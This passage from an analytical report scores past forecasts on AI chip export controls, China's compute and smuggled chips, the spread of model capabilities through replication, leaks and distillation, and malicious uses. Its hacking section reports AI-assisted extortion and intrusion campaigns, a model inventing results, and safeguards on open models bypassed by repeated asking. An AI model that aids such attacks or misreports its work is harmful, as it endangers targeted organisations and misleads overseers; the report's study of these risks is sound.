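Until early 2025 the rules only became stricter. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended the export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip's processor. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports to most of the world.

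The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new parts of that rule. It began requiring a licence for the H20 chip in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). China's government then restricted H20 imports. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended a rule that had extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates.

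The largest loosening came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips scoring below 21,000 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covers Nvidia's H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory, but not the newer B200, which is more than twice as fast. Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay American orders, an independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips, and sales of a product to China cannot exceed half its sales in the United States.

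Officials still presumed that they would deny licences for Chinese companies' operations outside China. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to sell controlled chips to Chinese companies anywhere. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, traces this requirement to November 2023. But a Chinese company could generally still rent time on chips abroad that somebody else owned.

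On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a 132-page interim rule that targets the renting of chips. Data centres and chip exporters must check whether their customers have owners in countries under American arms embargoes, including China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary saw an unusually high risk of diversion. A statement quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting round the restrictions "through remote computing arrangements". The rule came into force three days later (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*), but companies with sales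 under way have 90 days to obtain licences, so any effect will show up in 2027.

At the start of December 2026, the United States was more willing to sell H200s to buyers in China than it had been two years earlier, but less willing to let Chinese companies use American chips outside China. Congress was also considering including a bill on tracking exported chips in the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

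### China's share of AI compute

Estimates of China's share of AI compute range from 5% to more than 12%, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, and that this share had fallen over time. Adding its median estimate of smuggled chips, which that figure leaves out, brings the total to 8% or 9%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also includes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, and puts the share at about an eighth. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* similarly estimates from customs records that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

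The controls cannot account for the whole difference, because American companies had far more money to spend and would have bought more chips than Chinese ones anyway. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford's AI Index, puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion.

Black-market prices are better evidence that the controls matter. In one case that Epoch AI lists, chips worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million. Buyers would hardly pay double for something they could easily get legally. Chinese companies also imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which Nvidia had deliberately weakened, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the April 2025 restriction.

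Export controls don't account for all of China's chip shortage since 2025, because the Chinese government chose to restrict H20 imports that year. Officials presumably cared more about building a domestic chip industry than about getting more computing power immediately.

### Smuggled chips

No one knows how many chips smugglers have taken into China, but the number is large. For one of its two estimates, Epoch AI added up public allegations of chips diverted to China, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100s). It then adjusted for false allegations, shipments that never arrived and undiscovered cases. It guessed that investigators had found about a quarter of all diversion but thought the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

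The second method started from sales inside China. Journalists had found dozens of vendors openly offering banned chips, so the researchers multiplied the likely number of vendors by the amount each might sell, and got 700,000. Combining the two methods gave a median estimate of 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI compute but 3% of the world's.

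The two largest cases account for most of the allegations. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. They specifically allege that $510 million of it reached China. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so are unexplained, which does not prove that they are in China.

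Smuggling has also grown. An earlier study, CNAS (2025), estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's median estimates are 169,000 chips for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025. Customs records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

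Leaks on this scale weaken the controls, but they also support Hwang's claim that hardware is easier to monitor than software. Smugglers needed front companies, brokers and warehouses, and left invoices and customs entries that investigators could compare, while copying a file leaves far less evidence.

### China's own chips

Huawei is the best test of whether China can replace Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a quarter as many AI chips in 2026 as Nvidia sells, and Huawei's chips are much weaker.

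| 2026 estimates | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total compute | 880,000 H100-equivalents | 23 million H100-equivalents |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in 4-bit operations a second | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> (Ascend 950) | 13.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> (B300) |
| Transistors per square millimetre, best process in use | 113 million | 224 million |

Huawei's compute is less than 4% of Nvidia's. The Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate that puts Huawei at 1% to 2% of American production. The Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping the controls, expects the best American chips to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's best by 2027, up from five times when it wrote.

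Much of what Huawei has made so far also depended on foreign parts. According to The Decoder, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had got around the controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculation) made by TSMC. Huawei's leading 2025 chip, when examined, contained TSMC dies and South Korean memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign parts to run out during 2026.

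After that, the main problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese factories are only starting to make in quantity. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times the usable domestic supply in 2028 would raise that share only to about 11%. Epoch AI expects memory to become less of a constraint as Chinese production grows, but by then Nvidia will be further ahead in performance per chip. SMIC probably cannot get beyond a process equivalent to 5 nanometres this decade without advanced lithography machines.

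Huawei does better on some measures. At likely prices, its newest chip may offer as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's, and bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed when a model is generating text. Huawei also connects 384 chips in one high-speed system, while Nvidia's comparable system has 72. These strengths make Huawei a more serious alternative for running models than for training them. But data centres that use its chips are still comparatively small. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. At the same utilisation, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take under two weeks at Colossus 2 and more than five months at Horinger.

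### The gap between the models

Chinese models are much closer to the American frontier than one would expect from these figures. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to December 2025 they trailed the best American models by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

Two later tests by CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, gave similar results. In May, CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier and about as capable as GPT-5, while DeepSeek's own benchmarks placed it level with models only two months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, roughly matched GPT-5.2, released the previous December. It was closer to the frontier at hacking tasks, where it performed about as well as a model released in February.

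CAISI has a national interest in the result, but its method is more convincing than DeepSeek's. It chose its benchmarks in advance and included private ones, which developers cannot train on. V4 Pro did much worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the private tests and on a public set of hacking problems. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, for example, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On three public mathematics tests, both models scored at least 96%.

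The percentage gaps between US and Chinese models in news reports mislead because, when strong models score close to 100% on many benchmarks, the average difference shrinks even if one model is much better at the hardest tasks. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June 2026. Stanford's AI Index gave 2.7%, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October. A gap measured in months is less prone to this distortion, though it also depends on the benchmarks.

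The gap in months between China's models and the leading ones has no clear trend, which is hard for either side of the debate to explain. China's models did not fall further behind as its share of legally owned compute shrank, but they did not catch up either, despite better algorithms, smuggled chips and rented computing.

### What DeepSeek's low cost showed

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, became the main example in January 2025, when it released its reasoning model R1. In its technical report on V3, the model R1 was built on, the company said the final training run took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, which came to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, according to a paper the company published in *Nature* later in 2025.

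The V3 figure is credible for what it covers. Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute at 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip, which is a realistic speed for an H800. But the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, salaries, and the cost of owning the hardware. The 2,048 chips used in the run would have cost about $50 million at $25,000 each, the price of an H100 in several of the smuggling cases. If DeepSeek's research computing cost ten times as much as its final run, as OpenAI's did in 2024, V3 would have cost around $56 million to develop, which is still cheap, though this is only a rough guess.

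People who think the controls failed have a strong argument in DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, it scored about the same as xAI's Grok 3, which came out a month later and used nearly ninety times as much compute. The comparison somewhat favors DeepSeek, because that version of Grok 3 did not reason at length before answering, but the difference in compute is still very large.

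DeepSeek achieved this partly by working around the restrictions. V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each piece of text. DeepSeek's engineers also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage traffic between chips, which helped make up for the connection Nvidia had slowed. Hwang had warned in 2018 that restrictions could hasten this kind of work.

But the H800s DeepSeek used were legal to sell to China until October 2023 and did as much arithmetic as H100s. DeepSeek's success with them shows that the 2022 export threshold was in the wrong place, and is little evidence of what the company could have done without good chips. DeepSeek also published its efficient methods, so American developers could apply them to far larger clusters.

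In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the chip ban, not money. The Hudson Institute reports that leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have also publicly described limited access to computing. Chinese companies could gain from such complaints if they persuaded Washington to allow more chip sales, but black-market prices suggest that the shortage is real. DeepSeek also did not keep closing in on the leaders. Its R1 model came four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, while CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about eight months behind.

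Both readings can be right. A company with excellent engineers can train one very good model on a few thousand chips, but it needs many more to run dozens of large experiments at once, train bigger models and serve hundreds of millions of people.

### Denial, delay and scale

If the controls were meant to deny China advanced AI, they have failed. Chinese developers have trained models that match American ones from the previous winter, and there is no evidence that any capability is permanently out of their reach. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concluded that export controls "can at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts.

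The controls probably delayed Chinese models, but it is unclear by how much. Chinese models are seven months behind American ones, but American developers would have had some lead without the controls because they started earlier and spent more. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first rules took effect, so it doesn't show how large the gap was before them. The delay is much clearer for chips. Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's, and Epoch AI expects them to stay that far behind until at least 2030.

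Chip controls have had their strongest effect on scale. Chinese companies have fewer chips than they want and pay extra for many of them. According to Epoch AI, the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, although lower prices and weaker demand for paid software probably explain some of the gap. The limit on scale matters more as inference takes up more of the world's AI computing. It would matter even more if countries came to depend on millions of AI agents, since a rival with an equally good model but a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many.

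Whether the controls worked depends on their purpose. Khan and Flynn proposed keeping China dependent on imported chips, but the United States tried to restrict both chips and equipment. This makes some of their forecasts hard to score.

### The verdicts

Many commenters told the Commerce Department in 2018–19 that AI could not be subject to export controls. That was wrong for hardware, since four years of rules have restricted China's supply of chips. If they meant only that controls could not stop a determined rival from getting AI capabilities, they have been right so far. The claim is untested for software, because the government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted exports of the most advanced unpublished model weights.

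| Claim | Who made it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot be subject to export controls | Industry comments to the Commerce Department | Failed for chips, untested for software |
| Broad export controls on AI software are futile | Internet Association | Untested |
| If the United States restricts AI exports, foreign firms take over the sales | Center for Data Innovation | Held in part: Huawei gained buyers in China but makes less than 4% of Nvidia's compute |
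| Chip manufacturing stays concentrated because of economies of scale | *Slowing Moore's Law* | Held |
| Hardware is easier to monitor and control than software or data | Hwang | Held, despite large-scale smuggling |
| Rivalry over AI largely becomes rivalry over the chip supply chain | Hwang | Held for the United States and China |
| Controls on chip-making equipment constrain who can make cutting-edge AI chips | Flynn | Held |
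| Controlling chips before equipment leads the target country to make its own | Flynn | Untested: the United States restricted both in October 2022 |
| China does not build a competitive lithography industry by the end of 2029 | Khan | Untested: the deadline is three years away, though Epoch AI expects no success before 2030 |
| Without foreign equipment, China's chipmaking eventually falls back to 90 nanometres at best | Khan | Untested: Chinese factories still have foreign machines |
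| If all three supplier states deny equipment, China can hardly develop or maintain advanced factories | Khan and Flynn | Untested: the embargo is partial, and SMIC has moved from 14 to 7 nanometres under it |

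## How fast AI capabilities spread, and to whom

In the 2010s, people who expected AI to escape control rarely explained how a capability would spread from its first developer to everyone else. It can spread in three ways. Others can rebuild it, which takes chips, data and skill. They can get the model weights, if the developer publishes them or they leak, and then they need only enough hardware to run them. Once the weights are widely copied, nobody can recall them. The third way is to use the model through its owner's service, where the owner can watch for misuse, refuse requests, close accounts or shut down the service.

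### GPT-2 and the students who rebuilt it

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. It withheld the weights, the dataset and the training code, and published only a much smaller version of the model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening infected files). GPT-2 could write a coherent page after a few tries. About half its samples on familiar topics were reasonable, and it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

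OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model and publish their own. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first, and to give researchers time to discuss what the field should publish. In May it adopted a "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time and checking for misuse after each one. MIT Technology Review put the February version at 8% of the full model's size and the May version at roughly a quarter. In August OpenAI published a version about half the full size.

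Two days later, on 22 August, two master's students at Brown University published a full-size copy. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google donated. The students had never worked on language models before. They adapted the public code of a similar model called Grover and rebuilt OpenAI's dataset from its description, by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They asked OpenAI several times for missing details, without success. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the standard datasets.

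By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. But Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the institute behind Grover had both held back their biggest models, and the Brown students were the first to publish a full-size one. So withholding GPT-2 probably delayed the publication of a full-size model by about six months, because other developers who had the capability cooperated.

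OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. Its research partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, slightly above the 6.72 for the version already public.

This is good evidence for the software view on cost and speed, but weak evidence on danger, because GPT-2 was of little use to criminals. The low cost also depended on openness, since OpenAI had published its method and the students used other people's code and chips. OpenAI had predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less over time. It did publish less with its next model, though it also had commercial reasons to do so.

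### GPT-3 and the leak of LLaMA

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 and sold access to it through a service, but never published the weights. Training it cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing, about a hundred times as much as GPT-2, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Two students had replicated GPT-2, but no such pair replicated GPT-3.

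Open counterparts to GPT-3 took about two years to appear. In February 2022 EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, published a model with 20 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. In May Meta offered OPT, a model as large as GPT-3, to researchers on request. In July an international project of more than a thousand researchers published BLOOM, a slightly larger model trained on a French public supercomputer. Despite their size, OPT and BLOOM were generally weaker than GPT-3. Later that year MosaicML, a start-up, gave better evidence of spread when it claimed it could match GPT-3's quality for a tenth of the price.

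In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, to researchers whose applications it approved. Meta reported that the version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. About a week later somebody posted a download link for the models on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies had already spread widely. Within days a programmer had written software that ran the smallest version on a laptop.

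Meta had already sent the files to many people, any of whom could pass them on, so nobody had to break into its computers. In October 2022, intruders took the source code and models of NovelAI, a small company that sells an image generator. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French developer, leaked a model that Mistral had shared with that customer.

All three cases fit Allen and Chan's claim that leaked copies are nearly free. But the leaked models were some way behind the frontier, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than two weeks after LLaMA leaked. A state that stole a frontier model's weights would have strong reason to hide the theft, so the public record may well be incomplete.

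### Distillation

A model's capabilities can spread even if its developer keeps the weights private. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. In an early demonstration in March 2023, Stanford researchers further trained the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by one of OpenAI's models. The resulting model followed instructions in much the same way as OpenAI's. This cost less than $600 because the researchers started from LLaMA's weights, which had cost Meta far more to produce.

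Companies now accuse competitors of distilling their models on a large scale. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek has denied training R1 on OpenAI's answers, but accepts that the web text used to train its models contains a lot of AI-generated material. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect millions of answers from its Claude models.

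Outsiders can't check most of these accusations, and the accusers want protection from cheaper rivals. It is also unclear how much distillation contributes. Chinese developers clearly have skilled engineers and publish original methods, so a short gap doesn't show that they copied. The accusations do show that selling access to a model gives its owner less control than it seemed to in 2020. The owner can limit copying by spotting suspicious accounts, but anyone who spreads questions slowly across many accounts will look much like an ordinary customer.

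### The gap between closed and open-weight models

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date when the overall frontier was not significantly ahead of that model. The lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. In an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025, it was three months.

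The four-month figure is a low estimate. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older frontier model in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scores. The gap is six months if the open model's best-estimate score must be higher. The true gap is probably even longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and the leading closed developers do not always release their best models.

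*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. One simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier and then stalled. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

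| What testers compared | Lag behind the frontier | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capabilities | 3 months on average | January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI |
| General capabilities | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months | July 2026 | AISI |
| Long simulated attacks | about 7 months | July 2026 | AISI |
| Hacking, several benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
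| Judging furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Any open model that fits on one consumer chip | 6 to 12 months | August 2025 | Epoch AI |

The October and September figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Analysts disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. SemiAnalysis found that open models take half as long to catch up with each new generation, while Epoch AI's general measure of the lag has risen slightly. Part of the reason is that each method has its own bias. One method times how long an open model takes to reach a score that a closed model reached first. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis, points out that the first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky score, and that closed models get more attempts. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, describes the current equilibrium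 as "perpetual catch-up" and complains that a single number hides which capabilities the open models have caught up on. A fair summary is that the lag has been well under a year since 2023, and that nobody has shown it to be shrinking steadily.

Some of the gap between open and closed models exists because developers choose not to publish the weights of their best models. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scored nine points higher on Epoch AI's index, without publishing its weights. The open model was roughly level with one OpenAI had been selling since January.

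Hwang forecast that inference would move onto ordinary devices (see the last row of the table). Epoch AI found that a top gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. Small models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. Still, people do run useful models at home. Willison (2026), for example, describes running Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, which has 27 billion weights, on a laptop. The strongest open-weight models still can't run on such machines. For people who rent computing power instead, Epoch AI found that the price of generating text of a given quality fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

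### Why leaders stay ahead while older capabilities become cheap

It might seem odd that training gets cheaper for everyone and yet the same few companies stay in front. Pilz and colleagues explain it with a simple model. A developer invests $i$ dollars in training compute. Hardware turns the dollars into a number of operations, through a function $f_h$, and algorithms turn the operations into performance $p$, through a function $f_a$:

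$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, the investment needed to reach a fixed performance $p$ falls, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The performance that a fixed investment $i$ buys also rises, which they call the performance effect. Each improvement has both effects, so small developers can afford existing capabilities while large developers reach capabilities that nobody had before.

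The cost of matching GPT-2 shows the size of the access effect. OpenAI's 2019 training run took 5,376 chip-hours at $8 each. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder whom Willison quotes, spent three hours on eight Nvidia H100s training a model that beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. That took about 24 chip-hours at $3 each, or $73 in total. The price of a chip-hour fell by a factor of less than three, while faster chips and better methods together cut the number of chip-hours about 220-fold.

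| Capability | Early cost | Later cost | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling images in a standard test with 93% accuracy | over $1,000 (2017) | $5 (2021) | 3.8-fold |
| GPT-2's level | $43,000 (2019) | $73 (2026) | 2.5-fold |
| GPT-3's level | $4.6 million (2020) | about $460,000 (2022) | 3.2-fold |

These rates give a rough way to test Allen and Chan's claim that a developer could build powerful AI for under $1 million. If a capability first costs $C$ dollars and its cost falls by a factor of $r$ each year, it reaches $1 million after

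$$t = \frac{\ln(C / 10^6)}{\ln r}$$

years. For GPT-3, with $r$ between 2.5 and 3.8, that is one to two years, which fits what happened. For a model that costs $300 million today it would be four to six years, if the rates hold for models so much larger, which nobody knows.

GPT-4 is a harder test because OpenAI kept its methods secret. In June 2024 Google published Gemma 2 9B, a small model trained with about a fiftieth of GPT-4's compute. It scored 119.5 on Epoch AI's index, against 121.8 for the version of GPT-4 from a year earlier, and the margins of error overlap. At the price per operation that DeepSeek reported for V3, Gemma's training run would have cost around $700,000. But Google trained it partly on the outputs of a larger Google model, so a newcomer starting from nothing would have paid more, plus the cost of staff and failed experiments. Allen and Chan's figure therefore looks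 right for capabilities that are a few years old, if it covers only the final training run, but badly wrong for frontier models in any year since 2020.

Two complications in the model matter for control. First, it assumes everyone gets the same improvements, but leading developers can slow the access effect for others by keeping their algorithms secret, or let others skip the investment altogether by publishing weights. Second, some tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the best-funded developer has little advantage at that task. Writing phishing emails is probably close to its ceiling as well, whereas better models continue to have an advantage in finding unknown software flaws. The spread of AI capabilities therefore matters most for tasks where an old model is good enough to do harm.

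### How many developers there are

Allen and Chan also expected more actors to develop AI than nuclear or aerospace technology. Epoch AI's index covers models from at least 17 companies and institutes in the United States, China, France and the United Arab Emirates. It includes only organisations that train large language models, and many thousands of others adapt published models. By comparison, nine states have nuclear weapons and about thirty countries run nuclear power stations.

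Only five American companies and a few Chinese ones train models near the frontier, which is not many more than the number of nuclear-armed states. Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2030. Frontier models will use far more compute than that by then, so the projection describes wider access to a given level of capability (the access effect) rather than many new developers at the frontier.

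### Bostrom on openness and racing

Allen and Chan were mainly worried about who would get AI. A year earlier, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had asked how its spread would affect the leading developers. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), he argued that publishing code and ideas would make the race to superintelligence closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front.

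Bostrom thought a close race between AI developers was dangerous because the leader could not pause to work on safety. If a safety mechanism took six months to build and test after the rest of the system worked, a developer with a long lead could take the six months, but one with a short lead would lose the race to somebody less careful. A mechanism that made the AI a hundred times slower would create the same problem. Bostrom also saw an advantage in a close race, because a small group would be less likely to monopolise the technology. OpenAI's founders had given this as a reason for openness, and Elon Musk had said that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

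By the measured gaps, open-weight models catch up with the leader in about six months. Closed rivals are much closer. On Epoch AI's scores, the lead passed from Google to OpenAI, back to Google, and then to OpenAI again between November 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic was about four points behind the leader in December and less than one point behind in early February. If the leading company had paused for six months that winter, it would have lost its lead within weeks.

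Openness can't be the whole explanation, because these three companies keep the weights of their leading models private, but it did help create the race. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built every GPT model on it. People also carried ideas between companies, as Bostrom had noted they would. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who all signed the GPT-2 announcement, left OpenAI to found Anthropic. But money would probably have drawn several companies into the race anyway, and we can't observe how the 2010s would have gone if research had been closed. Bostrom's forecast that compute would separate developers once they shared the same algorithms has held up well, since compute now accounts for much of the difference between them.

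AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which people defending computer networks can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download an equally capable model. But four to seven months is a short time for a hospital or water company that replaces its software every ten years.

### The Malicious Use report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues published in February 2018, contains the period's most detailed forecast of what people would do with AI once it had spread. It covers technologies that already existed or that they found plausible within five years, so its forecasts can be tested against what had happened by February 2023. They expected attempts to limit the spread of code to fall short, as happened with GPT-2 and LLaMA.

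*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argued mainly that AI would remove a limit that labour placed on crime. A criminal could send a crude message to a million people or a carefully researched one to a single victim, but could not research a million victims, because that takes too much of a person's time. The report applied this argument to phishing and hacking. It also predicted that convincing fake speech and video would be used for fraud and political deception. Its forecasts about armed drones belong with the record on autonomous weapons.

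**Phishing.** Reliable AI-written phishing became possible just inside the five-year horizon, and widespread use came after it. In 2016 two researchers built a program that wrote tailored phishing posts on Twitter. But the models of the next few years wrote too unreliably for this, and OpenAI found nobody using GPT-2 this way in 2019. ChatGPT arrived in November 2022, less than three months before the five years ran out, and by January security researchers were finding discussions of it on criminal forums. In an experiment that Fred Heiding and colleagues published in 2024, 54% of recipients clicked the link in emails that an AI system had researched and written without help. Emails by human experts did equally well, while a generic message got 12%. In its 2025 security report, Microsoft cited the contrast between AI-written and generic emails as a reason to expect far more such attacks.

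**Hacking.** Very little of the predicted AI hacking had happened by February 2023. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to break into and extort at least 17 organisations. That November it described a campaign against about 30 targets by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Only a few of the attempts succeeded, and the model sometimes invented results. Early in 2026 Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking attacker with modest skills had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attacker relied on weak passwords and moved on when a network was well defended. In these attacks AI removed the trade-off that Brundage, Avin and colleagues had described,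 about two and a half years later than they predicted.

Attacking software with open-weight models is also getting easier. Browser makers publish the code of a security fix before most users receive the update, which shows attackers where the vulnerability is. In October 2026 Epoch AI used the open-weight GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The safeguards on these models are weak. AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop attacks on software.

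**Forgery** arrived when predicted. In 2019 criminals imitated an executive's voice to persuade the head of a British energy company to transfer €220,000. In March 2022 a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender, though it was clumsy and fooled few people. Frauds have since grown larger. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues. It is much harder to establish whether forgeries have changed the course of politics, and the report's political forecasts are too vague to score on that point.

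Most of what is known about AI-assisted hacking comes from the companies whose services the attackers used. These companies can see what their customers do, and they have reasons to publicise both the threat and their skill at catching it. Nobody can monitor a criminal running GLM-5.3 on rented chips in the same way. The incident record therefore contains a good deal of evidence about misuse through services and almost none about misuse of downloaded weights, the route that most worried people who held the software view.

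### The verdicts

Scharre's claim depended on AI staying as open and commercial as it was in 2019. Frontier developers have since become more secretive, but others still publish strong models within months, so the condition roughly holds.

| Claim | Who made it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A developer can build powerful AI for under $1 million | Allen and Chan | Held for capabilities a few years old, counting only the final training run; failed for frontier models |
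| Leaked copies of an AI system are nearly free | Allen and Chan | Held for copying, though large models remain expensive to run |
| More actors will develop AI than nuclear or aerospace technology | Allen and Chan | Held for AI as a whole; failed for frontier models |
| Inference spreads to ordinary devices | Hwang | Held, with a lag of roughly a year behind the frontier |
| Governments can't keep AI as a whole from spreading | Scharre | Held |
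| Efforts to limit the spread of code will not fully succeed | Brundage, Avin and colleagues | Held |
| Openness makes the race to superintelligence more closely competitive | Bostrom | Held in part: the race is close, but openness is only one cause; untested for its final stages |
| AI automates targeted phishing within five years | Brundage, Avin and colleagues | Held in part: the capability came just in time, wide use later |
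| AI automates much of the work of hacking within five years | Brundage, Avin and colleagues | Held in part: it happened in 2025 |
| Criminals and propagandists use convincing AI forgeries within five years | Brundage, Avin and colleagues | Held for fraud; held in part for politics, where the early forgeries were crude |

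## Whether autonomous weapons became common and whether states limited them

The quick spread of AI models does not show that autonomous weapons also spread, because weapons are harder to copy than files. The 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons predicted that they would be feasible within years and that, once a major military power pushed ahead with developing them, they would become cheap and common and reach terrorists and warlords.

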